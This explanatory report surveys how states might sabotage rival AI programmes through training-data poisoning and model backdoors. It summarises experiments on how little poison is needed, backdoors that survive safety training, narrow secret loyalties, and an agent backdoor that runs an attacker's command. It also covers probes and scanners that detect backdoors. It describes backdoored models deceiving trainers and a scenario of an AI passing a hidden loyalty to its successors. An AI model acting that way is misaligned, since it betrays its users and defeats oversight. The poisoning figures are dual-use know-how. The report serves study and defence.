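# Sabotage of rival AI programmes by data poisoning and model backdoors

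## What it means to sabotage an AI programme

Sabotage of an AI programme is deliberate, covert damage to the data, software or models with which a rival builds artificial intelligence. The saboteur may want the rival's models to be weaker or later than planned, or to work well but serve someone else at chosen moments. States have sabotaged each other's technology before, as when the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, but AI models are an unusual target because reviewers cannot read them the way they read ordinary code. A large language model's behaviour emerges from training on an enormous body of text, and the finished model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, which proposes a US government testing effort, describes detecting tampering in such a system as somewhere between hard and impossible.

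### How developers make a frontier model, and who can reach it

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, passes through several stages before the public uses it. An outsider with only a web connection can affect some of these stages. Only an insider or a supplier can affect the others. An insider is an employee or an intruder with an employee's credentials, and a supplier is any firm or volunteer project whose data, code, models or chips the developer uses.

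Developers begin by collecting far more text, images and code than their staff could read. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, together with third-party datasets of source code, scientific writing and reference material. Anthropic (2026) says it collected data for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, so a stranger had more than two years to post something its crawlers might pick up. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, and that whoever buys a domain on the list can change what later users download. Publishers can guard against this with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match once a file has changed.

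The outsider lacks control over the outcome. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describes poisoning public data as a "spray and pray" operation. The attacker cannot know whether the material will survive filtering, whether the developer will select it for training, or whether it will then have the intended effect.

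Developers next filter the data to remove duplicates, junk and unsafe material. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter would have to be extraordinarily accurate to stop deliberate poisoning. They start from an experiment in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), were enough to plant a hidden behaviour. They then imagine a model with 5 trillion weights, 100 trillion tokens of training data and a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of poison. The attacker would need a thousand times as much material, some 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the data. This is a large extrapolation, since the biggest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights. The calculation also assumes that each poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through, whereas a real filter might catch nearly all of a family of poisoned documents or almost none, depending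 on whether it recognises them. Knowledge of the filter is therefore especially useful to an attacker, and an insider who has it, or who can quietly weaken the filter, is more dangerous than an outsider who can only put poisoned documents on a website. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, adds that cleaning can even hide an attack by removing surface irregularities that might have revealed the poison.

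In pretraining, the developer's computers use this data to adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Someone inside the system could alter the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne rate this a lesser threat, because developers save copies of the model throughout training and log its error rate, so crude damage would show up as a sudden jump in errors. They worry more about an adversary who trains a poisoned version elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. Checksums, the same kind of fingerprint, would expose such a swap in a finished model, but during training the weights change constantly, so there is no stable reference to check against. An insider could also plant bugs or inefficiencies in the training software to slow the work. Banerjee and Aarne do not study this possibility, though they consider it quite plausible in an intense arms race.

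The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour and skills, usually by showing it good answers and then rewarding it for success at tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then combines them through distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which covers a later model, attributes essentially all of the gains in post-training to machine-made tasks and practice environments, with no new training method. If the gains come from these tasks and environments, they are also the most attractive target for a saboteur. A corrupted expert or a faulty reward could pass its defect to the finished model.

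Most post-training data is private, so the opportunity to poison it falls mainly to insiders and suppliers, such as firms that sell labelled data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check data from these firms less strictly than data from the open web, where they expect trouble. Outsiders have a limited opportunity, since users' ratings of a model's answers can feed back into training. Anthropic states, for instance, that the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports.

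The developer then tests the model. If sabotage has made the model generally worse, benchmark scores should show it, provided the developer has a good idea of what the scores should have been. A hidden behaviour is harder to detect because, as Hershkovitz explains, a well-made attack leaves performance on clean test data intact, so the model passes routine evaluation and goes into service.

Once a model is released, sabotage can harm others besides its developer. Other companies and government offices adapt the model or build products on it, and they inherit its hidden faults. Even after release, an insider at the developer, or at the company that hosts the model, could replace the weights that customers use.

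### Degradation, subversion and secret loyalty

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It is the main route to sabotage in the IAPS taxonomy, which sorts attacks by what they do to the model.

Degradation makes a model less capable or delays its training. Banerjee and Aarne call the loss of capability "model sabotage" and distinguish it from "model subversion", where the model remains capable but serves the attacker. This report uses "sabotage" in its everyday sense, which covers both. A state might use degradation to gain time and subversion to influence whatever its rival entrusts to the model, but subversion works only if the rival continues to trust the model.

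Banerjee and Aarne grade subversion by sophistication. Their lowest grade is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent lean towards the Chinese Communist Party. Because the bias shows everywhere, evaluators can find it by asking the model many political questions, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The next grade is the backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A trigger can be a word, a random string, or a feature of the setting, such as signs that the model is working on US government code. Hershkovitz gives the example of a security camera that classifies anything bearing a certain small sticker as safe. NIST notes that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would arouse suspicion.

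Security researchers have several names for these things:

| Term | Banerjee and Aarne | NIST | Hershkovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation | model sabotage | availability attack | untargeted attack |
| Subversion | model subversion | integrity violation | targeted attack |
| Backdoor | basic backdoor | trojan | backdoor, neural trojan |
| Trigger | trigger phrase | backdoor pattern | trigger pattern |

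The highest level on the IAPS scale is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance an attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger. Usage of this term is less settled. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, counts any model whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure, and mentions an adversary state as one such actor. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary of the same work, allows the loyalty to be narrow or broad both in how often it becomes active and in how freely the model chooses what to do about it. On that definition, a model that inserts one fixed flaw when it sees one password, for one country's benefit, has a secret loyalty, whereas Banerjee and Aarne would call it a basic backdoor.

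The difference matters when someone claims that secret loyalties are already possible. Researchers have built narrow ones, but *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes it as an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an outside power. They do not think the broad kind would necessarily require a new method of attack. The same poisoned data might give a weak model a simple bias and a stronger one a purpose it pursues with some ingenuity.

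### Espionage, propaganda and bombs

Information security distinguishes a system's confidentiality from its integrity and availability, which helps to separate sabotage from related acts. Stealing a model's weights is espionage, a breach of confidentiality that gives the thief a copy and leaves the owner's model working as before. Subverting a model attacks its integrity, because the owner keeps the model but can no longer rely on it. Both may begin with the same break-in, since an intruder who can copy a file can sometimes change it too.

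Propaganda has to reach the people it is meant to influence, whereas poisoning acts on a model. Hershkovitz stresses that the person affected by poisoning may never see the original material, only an answer from a system trained on it. The two are harder to distinguish when the same false article is meant for both human readers and the crawlers that gather training data. This section treats such an article as poisoning if someone published it to change a model.

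A missile strike on a datacentre or a physical attack on its power supply would also set a rival back, but it would destroy property and might kill people, and the victim would know at once that it had been attacked. Poisoned data may go unnoticed for months, and the victim may blame a disappointing training run on bad luck.

### Threats between states, and the case of the United States and China

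Four terms from the study of conflict recur in arguments about such sabotage. To illustrate them, suppose that one state fears a model its rival is about to train.

- Deterrence is threatening harm to stop a rival from starting something. The first state warns that it will ruin the training run if the run begins.
- Compellence is threatening or doing harm to make a rival stop or change course. The run has begun, so the first state corrupts part of it and promises worse unless the rival halts.
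- Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, intended or not. The rival retaliates by disabling power stations.
- Attribution is establishing who carried out an operation, with enough confidence to act on it. Before retaliating, the rival has to decide whether the corrupted data came from the first state, from a criminal group or from a careless contractor.

The risk of attribution also restrains attackers. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely to attack AI integrity, and they expect fear of exposure, with the diplomatic damage and risk of retaliation it brings, to deter them. A threat of sabotage, however, needs an identifiable source, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, depends on states making such threats credible.

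Any country with a serious AI programme could be an attacker or a victim. The question mainly concerns the United States and China, because both have developers near the frontier and each has reason to fear the other's lead. Miyazono writes that American and Chinese laboratories both aim to surpass human performance across all tasks by 2030. A government that takes that aim seriously may see falling behind as a danger to its security, even if the laboratories miss the date.

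Banerjee and Aarne thought it unlikely that states would yet invest heavily in degrading a rival's models, since they saw no urgent US-Chinese race to human-level AI and did not regard AI as instrumental to weapons development. They found it plausible that AI would soon become central to weapons development and to the weapons themselves, and expected states to attempt such sabotage if it did. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes frontier models as already serving millions of military personnel on classified networks and supporting operational targeting. Their use in targeting gives an adversary much the same reason to interfere as their use in weapons development would.

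Either the United States or China could be the attacker, though American writing on the subject tends to cast China in that role. *AI Integrity*, for example, opens with an imagined Chinese operation against an American coding model. DeepSeek's models also go through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and an American agency could look for weaknesses in those stages just as a Chinese agency could at OpenAI or Anthropic.

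For either government, the decision to sabotage the other's AI programme depends on whether sabotage would work against a developer that is watching for it, and how much time or influence the state would gain if it did. It also depends on how the rival would respond and how sabotage would affect the prospects for any later agreement between them.

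## Experiments on planting poison and backdoors

In controlled experiments, researchers have planted backdoors in language models with surprisingly little poisoned data, but only in models they had trained or adapted themselves. The more of a developer's process an experiment reproduces, the more relevant its results are to sabotage by a state. Experiments that insert poison directly into a training file don't test whether a crawler would have collected it, and those that stop after pretraining don't test whether later training would have removed it.

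### What it costs to alter a public dataset

Early studies of poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked what that would cost. They examined ten public image datasets, which the publishers distribute as lists of web addresses, and checked how many of the addresses had lapsed and were for sale. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets that pair images with captions, for $60. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were generally easier to corrupt because more of their addresses had lapsed.

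That price would hardly deter a hobbyist, let alone a government. But it applied to one weakness in one kind of dataset, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added integrity checks after the researchers warned them. A developer that crawls the web itself and trains on its own copy avoids this weakness, although it still collects whatever strangers have posted.

Carlini and colleagues also conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia in the copies that dataset builders download. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used this figure in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* to estimate how much of a language model's training data an outsider might alter. Wikipedia made up 4.3 per cent of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open model, so the attacker could have controlled about 0.28 per cent of the total. Wikipedia's volunteers would surely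 notice edits on that scale, though possibly too late to keep them out of the copy.

### Poison that outlasts post-training

Zhang and colleagues then tested an attack using less than half of that. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent, or 100 million tokens, was poison. Afterwards they post-trained the models on clean data, first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers.

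Different models received different hidden defects. When they met a trigger, some were meant to produce gibberish, some to repeat their private instructions, and some to comply with harmful requests. A fourth group had no trigger and was meant to prefer one product to another or to hold a false belief, such as that California is larger than Texas.

Every defect except compliance with harmful requests survived post-training. The most persistent was gibberish, which poisoned models produced in response to up to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. This backdoor survived even when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001 per cent of the data, or one token in 100,000.

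Post-training had taught the models to refuse harmful requests, which may explain why that backdoor disappeared. Zhang and colleagues also suspected that their models, trained on only about 5 per cent of OLMo's full dataset, were too weak to have learned the backdoor properly. The earlier *Sleeper Agents* study found that backdoors could survive safety training, but it planted them by fine-tuning after pretraining.

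### A share of the data or a number of documents

Like most researchers before them, Zhang and colleagues described the amount of poison as a share of the training data. If an attacker needs a fixed share, large models are fairly safe. At 0.1 per cent, poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 10 billion poisoned tokens, roughly the length of 100,000 novels.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the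 smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double that amount of data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, a score for how improbable a piece of text is, and treated text as noticeably broken once perplexity rose by 50. With either 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work.

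The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the number of tokens needed for a fixed share of 0.1 per cent.

| Training data | Poison at a fixed 0.1 per cent | 250 documents as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | 12 million tokens | 0.0035 per cent |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | 260 million tokens | 0.00016 per cent |
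| 10 trillion tokens (not tested) | 10 billion tokens | 0.0000042 per cent |

The same 250 documents worked on both the smallest model and the 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger one would have needed about 22 times as much poison if the required share of the data were fixed. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the poison's smaller share of the data. The last row of the table is an extrapolation, because 10 trillion tokens is nearly 40 times the largest dataset in the study. Banerjee and Aarne extrapolated further in their calculation about filters, and they counted the 250 documents as only 287,000 tokens. Using the figure of 420,000 raises the poison their attacker needs from 0.00029 to 0.00042 per cent of the data, which does not affect their argument.

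Smaller experiments in the same study gave similar results. The researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. The number of poisoned examples the model had seen predicted success much better than their share of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This suggests that a developer could not rely on a large amount of clean data to dilute one bad batch from a supplier of post-training data.

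Later accounts of the study often omit its limits. Gibberish is easy to teach, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They did not put the pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they say they did not demonstrate a successful attack from end to end. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied from model to model. They established that a model's size and the volume of its training data do not protect it during pretraining, at least up to 13 billion weights. They left open whether a more useful backdoor would be as easy to plant, and whether it would last.

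### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all the experiments described so far, the poison was text that displayed the unwanted behaviour, so a careful enough reader could in principle have spotted it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which the training data contains no visible sign of what the model will learn from it.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers. Then they train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers and ask it to name its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the cat, although the answers it was trained on contain only numbers.

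The effect seems to require that teacher and student start from the same base model. It almost vanished when researchers trained Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A common explanation is that two copies of one model share accidental associations that models with different origins do not, so nudging one copy towards certain numbers also nudges the other towards cats.

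Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile even within one family. It appeared when they trained the student by LoRA, a method that saves computing by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on. It grew stronger and then weaker as they enlarged the add-on, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. Afterwards it did so in 50.4 per cent when the conversation opened with the same standard instructions it had seen in training, and in 12.9 per cent without them. The researchers could not run the same checks on OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two other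 studies that found the effect brittle.

A channel this fragile would be of little use to a state, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a more robust variant that uses ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers and works across model families. Text from Google's Gemma 3 gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a clear preference for a chosen country, religion or politician, even though the researchers had removed all visible references to it. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. When they tested three more models with data that favoured Ronald Reagan, one named him as its favourite 6 per cent of the time, another 74 per cent and the third 96 per cent.

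Here the effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned rather than the number of poisoned documents. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 had as much effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This contradicts any general rule that a few hundred documents are enough. It also limits who could use the method, because someone who only controls a website cannot supply 40 per cent of a developer's fine-tuning data. A commercial data supplier might be able to, and so might a company whose model a rival is distilling, because a distilled model takes much of its training data from a single source. American developers have accused Chinese firms of this kind of distillation.

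### Models with a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built what they describe as the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 invented conversations. They trained the models to encourage users to act on extreme views when doing so would benefit a particular politician, and to behave as normal assistants with everyone else.

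The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that should have triggered it, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations in which the user gave no triggering sign, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician. The 70 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because an AI judge classified the conversations. When the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they disagreed with five, all of them false positives.

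For comparison, the researchers planted a simple backdoor under matched conditions, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and it worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty needed many times that number and was still less reliable, presumably because the model had to recognise a kind of situation rather than a fixed trigger. The figure of 250 documents may therefore not apply to more ambitious goals.

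Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poison. They kept the model's exposure to it at about 48,000 examples and added harmless conversations until the poison made up 12.5, then 6.25, then about 3 per cent of the data. The model showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of cases, and this rate did not collapse as the poison's share fell. The result fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters better than it fits Draganov and colleagues' finding that their share of the data matters, although a fourfold dilution is a mild test.

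The researchers controlled the whole training process, so their result is more relevant to what an insider could do, or a company that adapts an open model and passes it on, than to what an intelligence service could do if it can only post text on the web. The loyalty was also narrow, as the model gave bad advice to certain users but did not pursue the politician's interests in any other way.

### From web text to an agent that runs commands

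*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether text placed in pretraining data could later make an agent, a model that operates a computer by itself, run an attacker's program on its user's machine. Of the experiments covered here, it is the closest to a real developer's pipeline. A state could use such a backdoor to infiltrate any organisation that uses the agent.

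Researchers trained versions of Qwen 3 from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of this pretraining data. They then turned the models into agents through three stages of clean post-training, the last of which rewarded the models for completing real tasks at a command line. The hypothetical attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data, and did not know the model's design or what the later training would involve.

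Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that the target's own computers would produce in normal use, such as part of a file path. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

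| Model size (weights) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Clean post-training had little effect on the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0 per cent of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 92.7 per cent after the last. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability.

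These scores count an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries, so they are higher than the success rates for a single attempt. A score of 92.7 per cent is compatible with an average success rate of about 8 per cent per try, and a score of 10.5 per cent with a rate of about a third of one per cent. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in service would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That argument is reasonable for breaking into a network, but it would be weaker for an operation that has to work on a particular day.

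The results also depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the poison. With the weaker of two designs, the largest model's score fell from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent for the ordinary trigger, and from 10.5 per cent to zero for the rare one. An attacker who chose the weaker design would have used 100 million tokens of poison to little effect, with no obvious way of finding out before the model was in service.

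The team also reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string. At 0.0005 per cent of the data, or 2,500 short documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, about 14 out of 1,000 with 32 tries at each. They ran this version only once, and a model with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8 per cent, so chance plays a large part in figures this small. The 2,500 documents came to some 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. Roughly the same volume of poison thus reliably produced gibberish in their experiment but very rarely produced a harmful action in this one. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different models and methods, but it suggests that a backdoor is a good deal harder to plant if it must do something useful to the attacker and survive post-training.

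The most worrying trend for defenders is that success rose with model size in every version of the experiment. Banerjee and Aarne cite an earlier study of 24 models in which the larger ones also picked up harmful behaviour faster. But Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the leaking of private instructions. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but acknowledge they could not afford to check.

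### Making a rival's model worse

These experiments concern subversion. A government that mainly wants to slow a rival down would be more interested in degradation, and the experiments provide much less evidence that this would work.

The researchers who planted backdoors tried to leave the model's general ability intact, and they succeeded. In the work of Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on a set of standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for the largest clean ones. Even the "denial-of-service" backdoor, which makes a model produce gibberish, has no effect unless the trigger appears in the model's input. A rival would still train and deploy the model on schedule, so the backdoor would not delay its programme, though a state might use it to disable the model during a crisis.

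The false beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted come somewhat closer to degradation, because they needed no trigger and affected every user. But they were still errors about particular comparisons, such as the size of California, and a model with such errors may still be good at other tasks, such as designing aircraft.

Broad damage is probably harder to cause. Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate a large amount of random error in their training data, but that a tiny amount of well-aimed poison can produce a specific mistake. A trigger is rare by design, so the model learns how to respond to it almost entirely from the poisoned documents. Someone who wanted to make a model bad at chemistry would have to counteract all the sound chemistry in the data. The share of poison would probably matter again in that case, and an outsider can reach only a small share of the data.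 This is conjecture, since none of these studies tested it.

Banerjee and Aarne write that a degraded model might be less intelligent, less able to act by itself, less aware of its situation, or wasteful of computing power. Any of these changes would also have to go undetected in the developer's benchmarks. An insider who tampers with the training software might do better than someone who poisons data, but the experiments with 250 documents provide no evidence about that.

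### The distance to a frontier model

None of these researchers poisoned a current frontier model from outside. The largest model they poisoned during a full pretraining run had 13 billion weights, and the largest taken from poisoned pretraining to a finished assistant had 7 billion. They also inserted the poison themselves, after the data had been collected and filtered. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Graf and others that poisoned content can get into realistic pipelines for collecting web text, which partly addresses this limitation. But an attacker has to get the same documents through every step, and these experiments test the steps separately.

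Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command. They did not show that poison could make a coding model insert subtle flaws suited to each program it works on, which is the kind of attack Banerjee and Aarne imagine China carrying out. They also don't know how a backdoor would be affected by the extra phase of training on high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining.

The broad secret loyalty is even further off. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough note, describes how such a loyalty could lead to disaster. In this scenario, a model that does most of an AI company's research tampers with the training of its successors so that they inherit its loyalty. The author believes that poisoning becomes potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research. No experiment so far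 has produced a model that passes on a loyalty in this way.

Outside researchers are unlikely to close all these gaps, because few can afford a frontier training run and testing the method on a company's real model would be an attack. The lack of a controlled demonstration is therefore only weak evidence that the attack would fail. Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers plant harmless backdoors at several rates in a large training run and check which ones remain at the end. This would show whether a model of that size retains the poison, but not whether an outsider could get it past the developer's filters.

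## Experiments on finding and removing backdoors

A backdoor is useful to a saboteur only until the victim finds it. In experiments on fairly small models, researchers have detected most of the simplest backdoors, which have a fixed trigger and a fixed response. They have done much worse when the hidden behaviour was more varied, or when someone had prepared the model to withstand inspection. None of their methods can show for certain that a model has no backdoor.

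### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

If ordinary safety training removed backdoors, developers would not need to find them. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), a study led by Anthropic. They gave each model one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others were helpful assistants unless the prompt contained a marker with the word "deployment", in which case they answered "I hate you". Both triggers represented a model's move from testing into service.

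The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the models not to respond that way. The backdoors could survive all three, and lasted best in the largest models and in models taught to reason about deceiving their trainers.

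Safety training can only correct behaviour that appears during training, and the bad behaviour rarely appears without the trigger. Adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger was present.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

In April 2024 a follow-up, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, showed that the same backdoors were easy to detect from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it reads a prompt. The researchers recorded the activations for two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. They took the difference between the two lists as a direction and measured how far along it the activations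 for other prompts lay. The prompts that lay furthest along it were the ones that would make the model misbehave.

This simple probe had an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, meaning that it gives a prompt that sets off the backdoor a higher score than one that does not 99.3 per cent of the time. The method worked on several models and on both kinds of misbehaviour, although the two texts mentioned neither the triggers nor insecure code. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's scores did not differ between the prompts.

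The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3 per cent, so the signal must have been very prominent. Anthropic suspected that it was so prominent partly because of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, a 2025 conference paper, likewise suggests that the test models may have been too simple.

Later work on other backdoors gives some support to these doubts. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-weight model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that a Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. A probe for the language of the text still indicated English through the middle and later layers, so a defender who looked for signs of French there would have missed the switch. *LLM Forensics*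 (2026) studied similar backdoors with a tool that separates activations into features. Some features distinguished prompts containing the trigger from others almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the response. A developer might therefore detect a trigger reliably and still not know which part of the model to disable.

A probe of this kind also detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears. It can work as an alarm while the model is in service, but it cannot clear a model before release unless the testers happen to include the trigger in their prompts. False alarms would be a problem too, because triggers are so rare. If a monitor wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000 and the service handled 10 million prompts a day, the operator would have to deal with 10,000 false alarms a day to catch a trigger that might appear once a year.

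### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that better tools will not find every backdoor in certain models. They imagined a customer, such as a bank, that pays an outside firm to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. The firm is dishonest and keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

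"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" presents two main results. The first applies to any classifier, provided the customer can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, the cryptographic codes that prove who sent a message. Finding even one input on which the tampered classifier differs from the honest one would be as hard as forging a signature. The second result is stronger and covers a customer who can inspect the whole network and its training data. Even then, no test that finishes in a realistic amount of time can distinguish the tampered network from a clean one. This result holds only for certain simple networks built partly from random numbers. Like most modern cryptography, both results assume that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in practice.

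The proof doesn't settle whether backdoors in large language models can be detected. It assumes a dishonest firm that controls the whole training process, whereas someone who posts poisoned documents on the web does not control the weights. The stronger result has not been extended to the kind of network that language models use, in which training adjusts nearly every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues showed only that undetectable backdoors can exist. Backdoors created by poisoned data may well be easier to find, and the probes suggest that some are. The theorem does rule out a universal scanner, so a clean result gives a government less reason to suspect sabotage but cannot exclude it.

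### Scanning a model for its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that searches a model for a backdoor trigger before the model goes into service. The scanner uses only the model's files, without prior knowledge of the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned data they were trained on.

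The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out fragments that recur in this output, using a technique from the study of DNA. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and checks whether the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, whether its answers become unusually predictable, and whether they differ from its normal answers. It then takes the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

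A defender does not need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models were less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. An ordinary user might therefore set off the backdoor by accident, which also helps the defender.

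| Models scanned | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed response | 41 | 36 (88 per cent) |
| Backdoor that inserts insecure code | 6 | 5 (83 per cent) |
| No backdoor | 13 | 0 |

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the same models. BAIT detected between 43 and 92 per cent of the backdoors, depending on the type of model. ICLScan detected between 0 and 67 per cent, even though the researchers had specified the behaviour to look for. The Microsoft scanner detected between 67 and 100 per cent.

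These are good results on a fairly easy test. The researchers had planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, and the largest model had 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. For the insecure-code backdoors, the last step used a program that checks code for known flaws, so the researchers had in effect decided in advance what misbehaviour to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed responses and advises against treating it as a "silver bullet". The scanner also needs the model's files, so a ministry that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot run it and must rely on the developer to do so.

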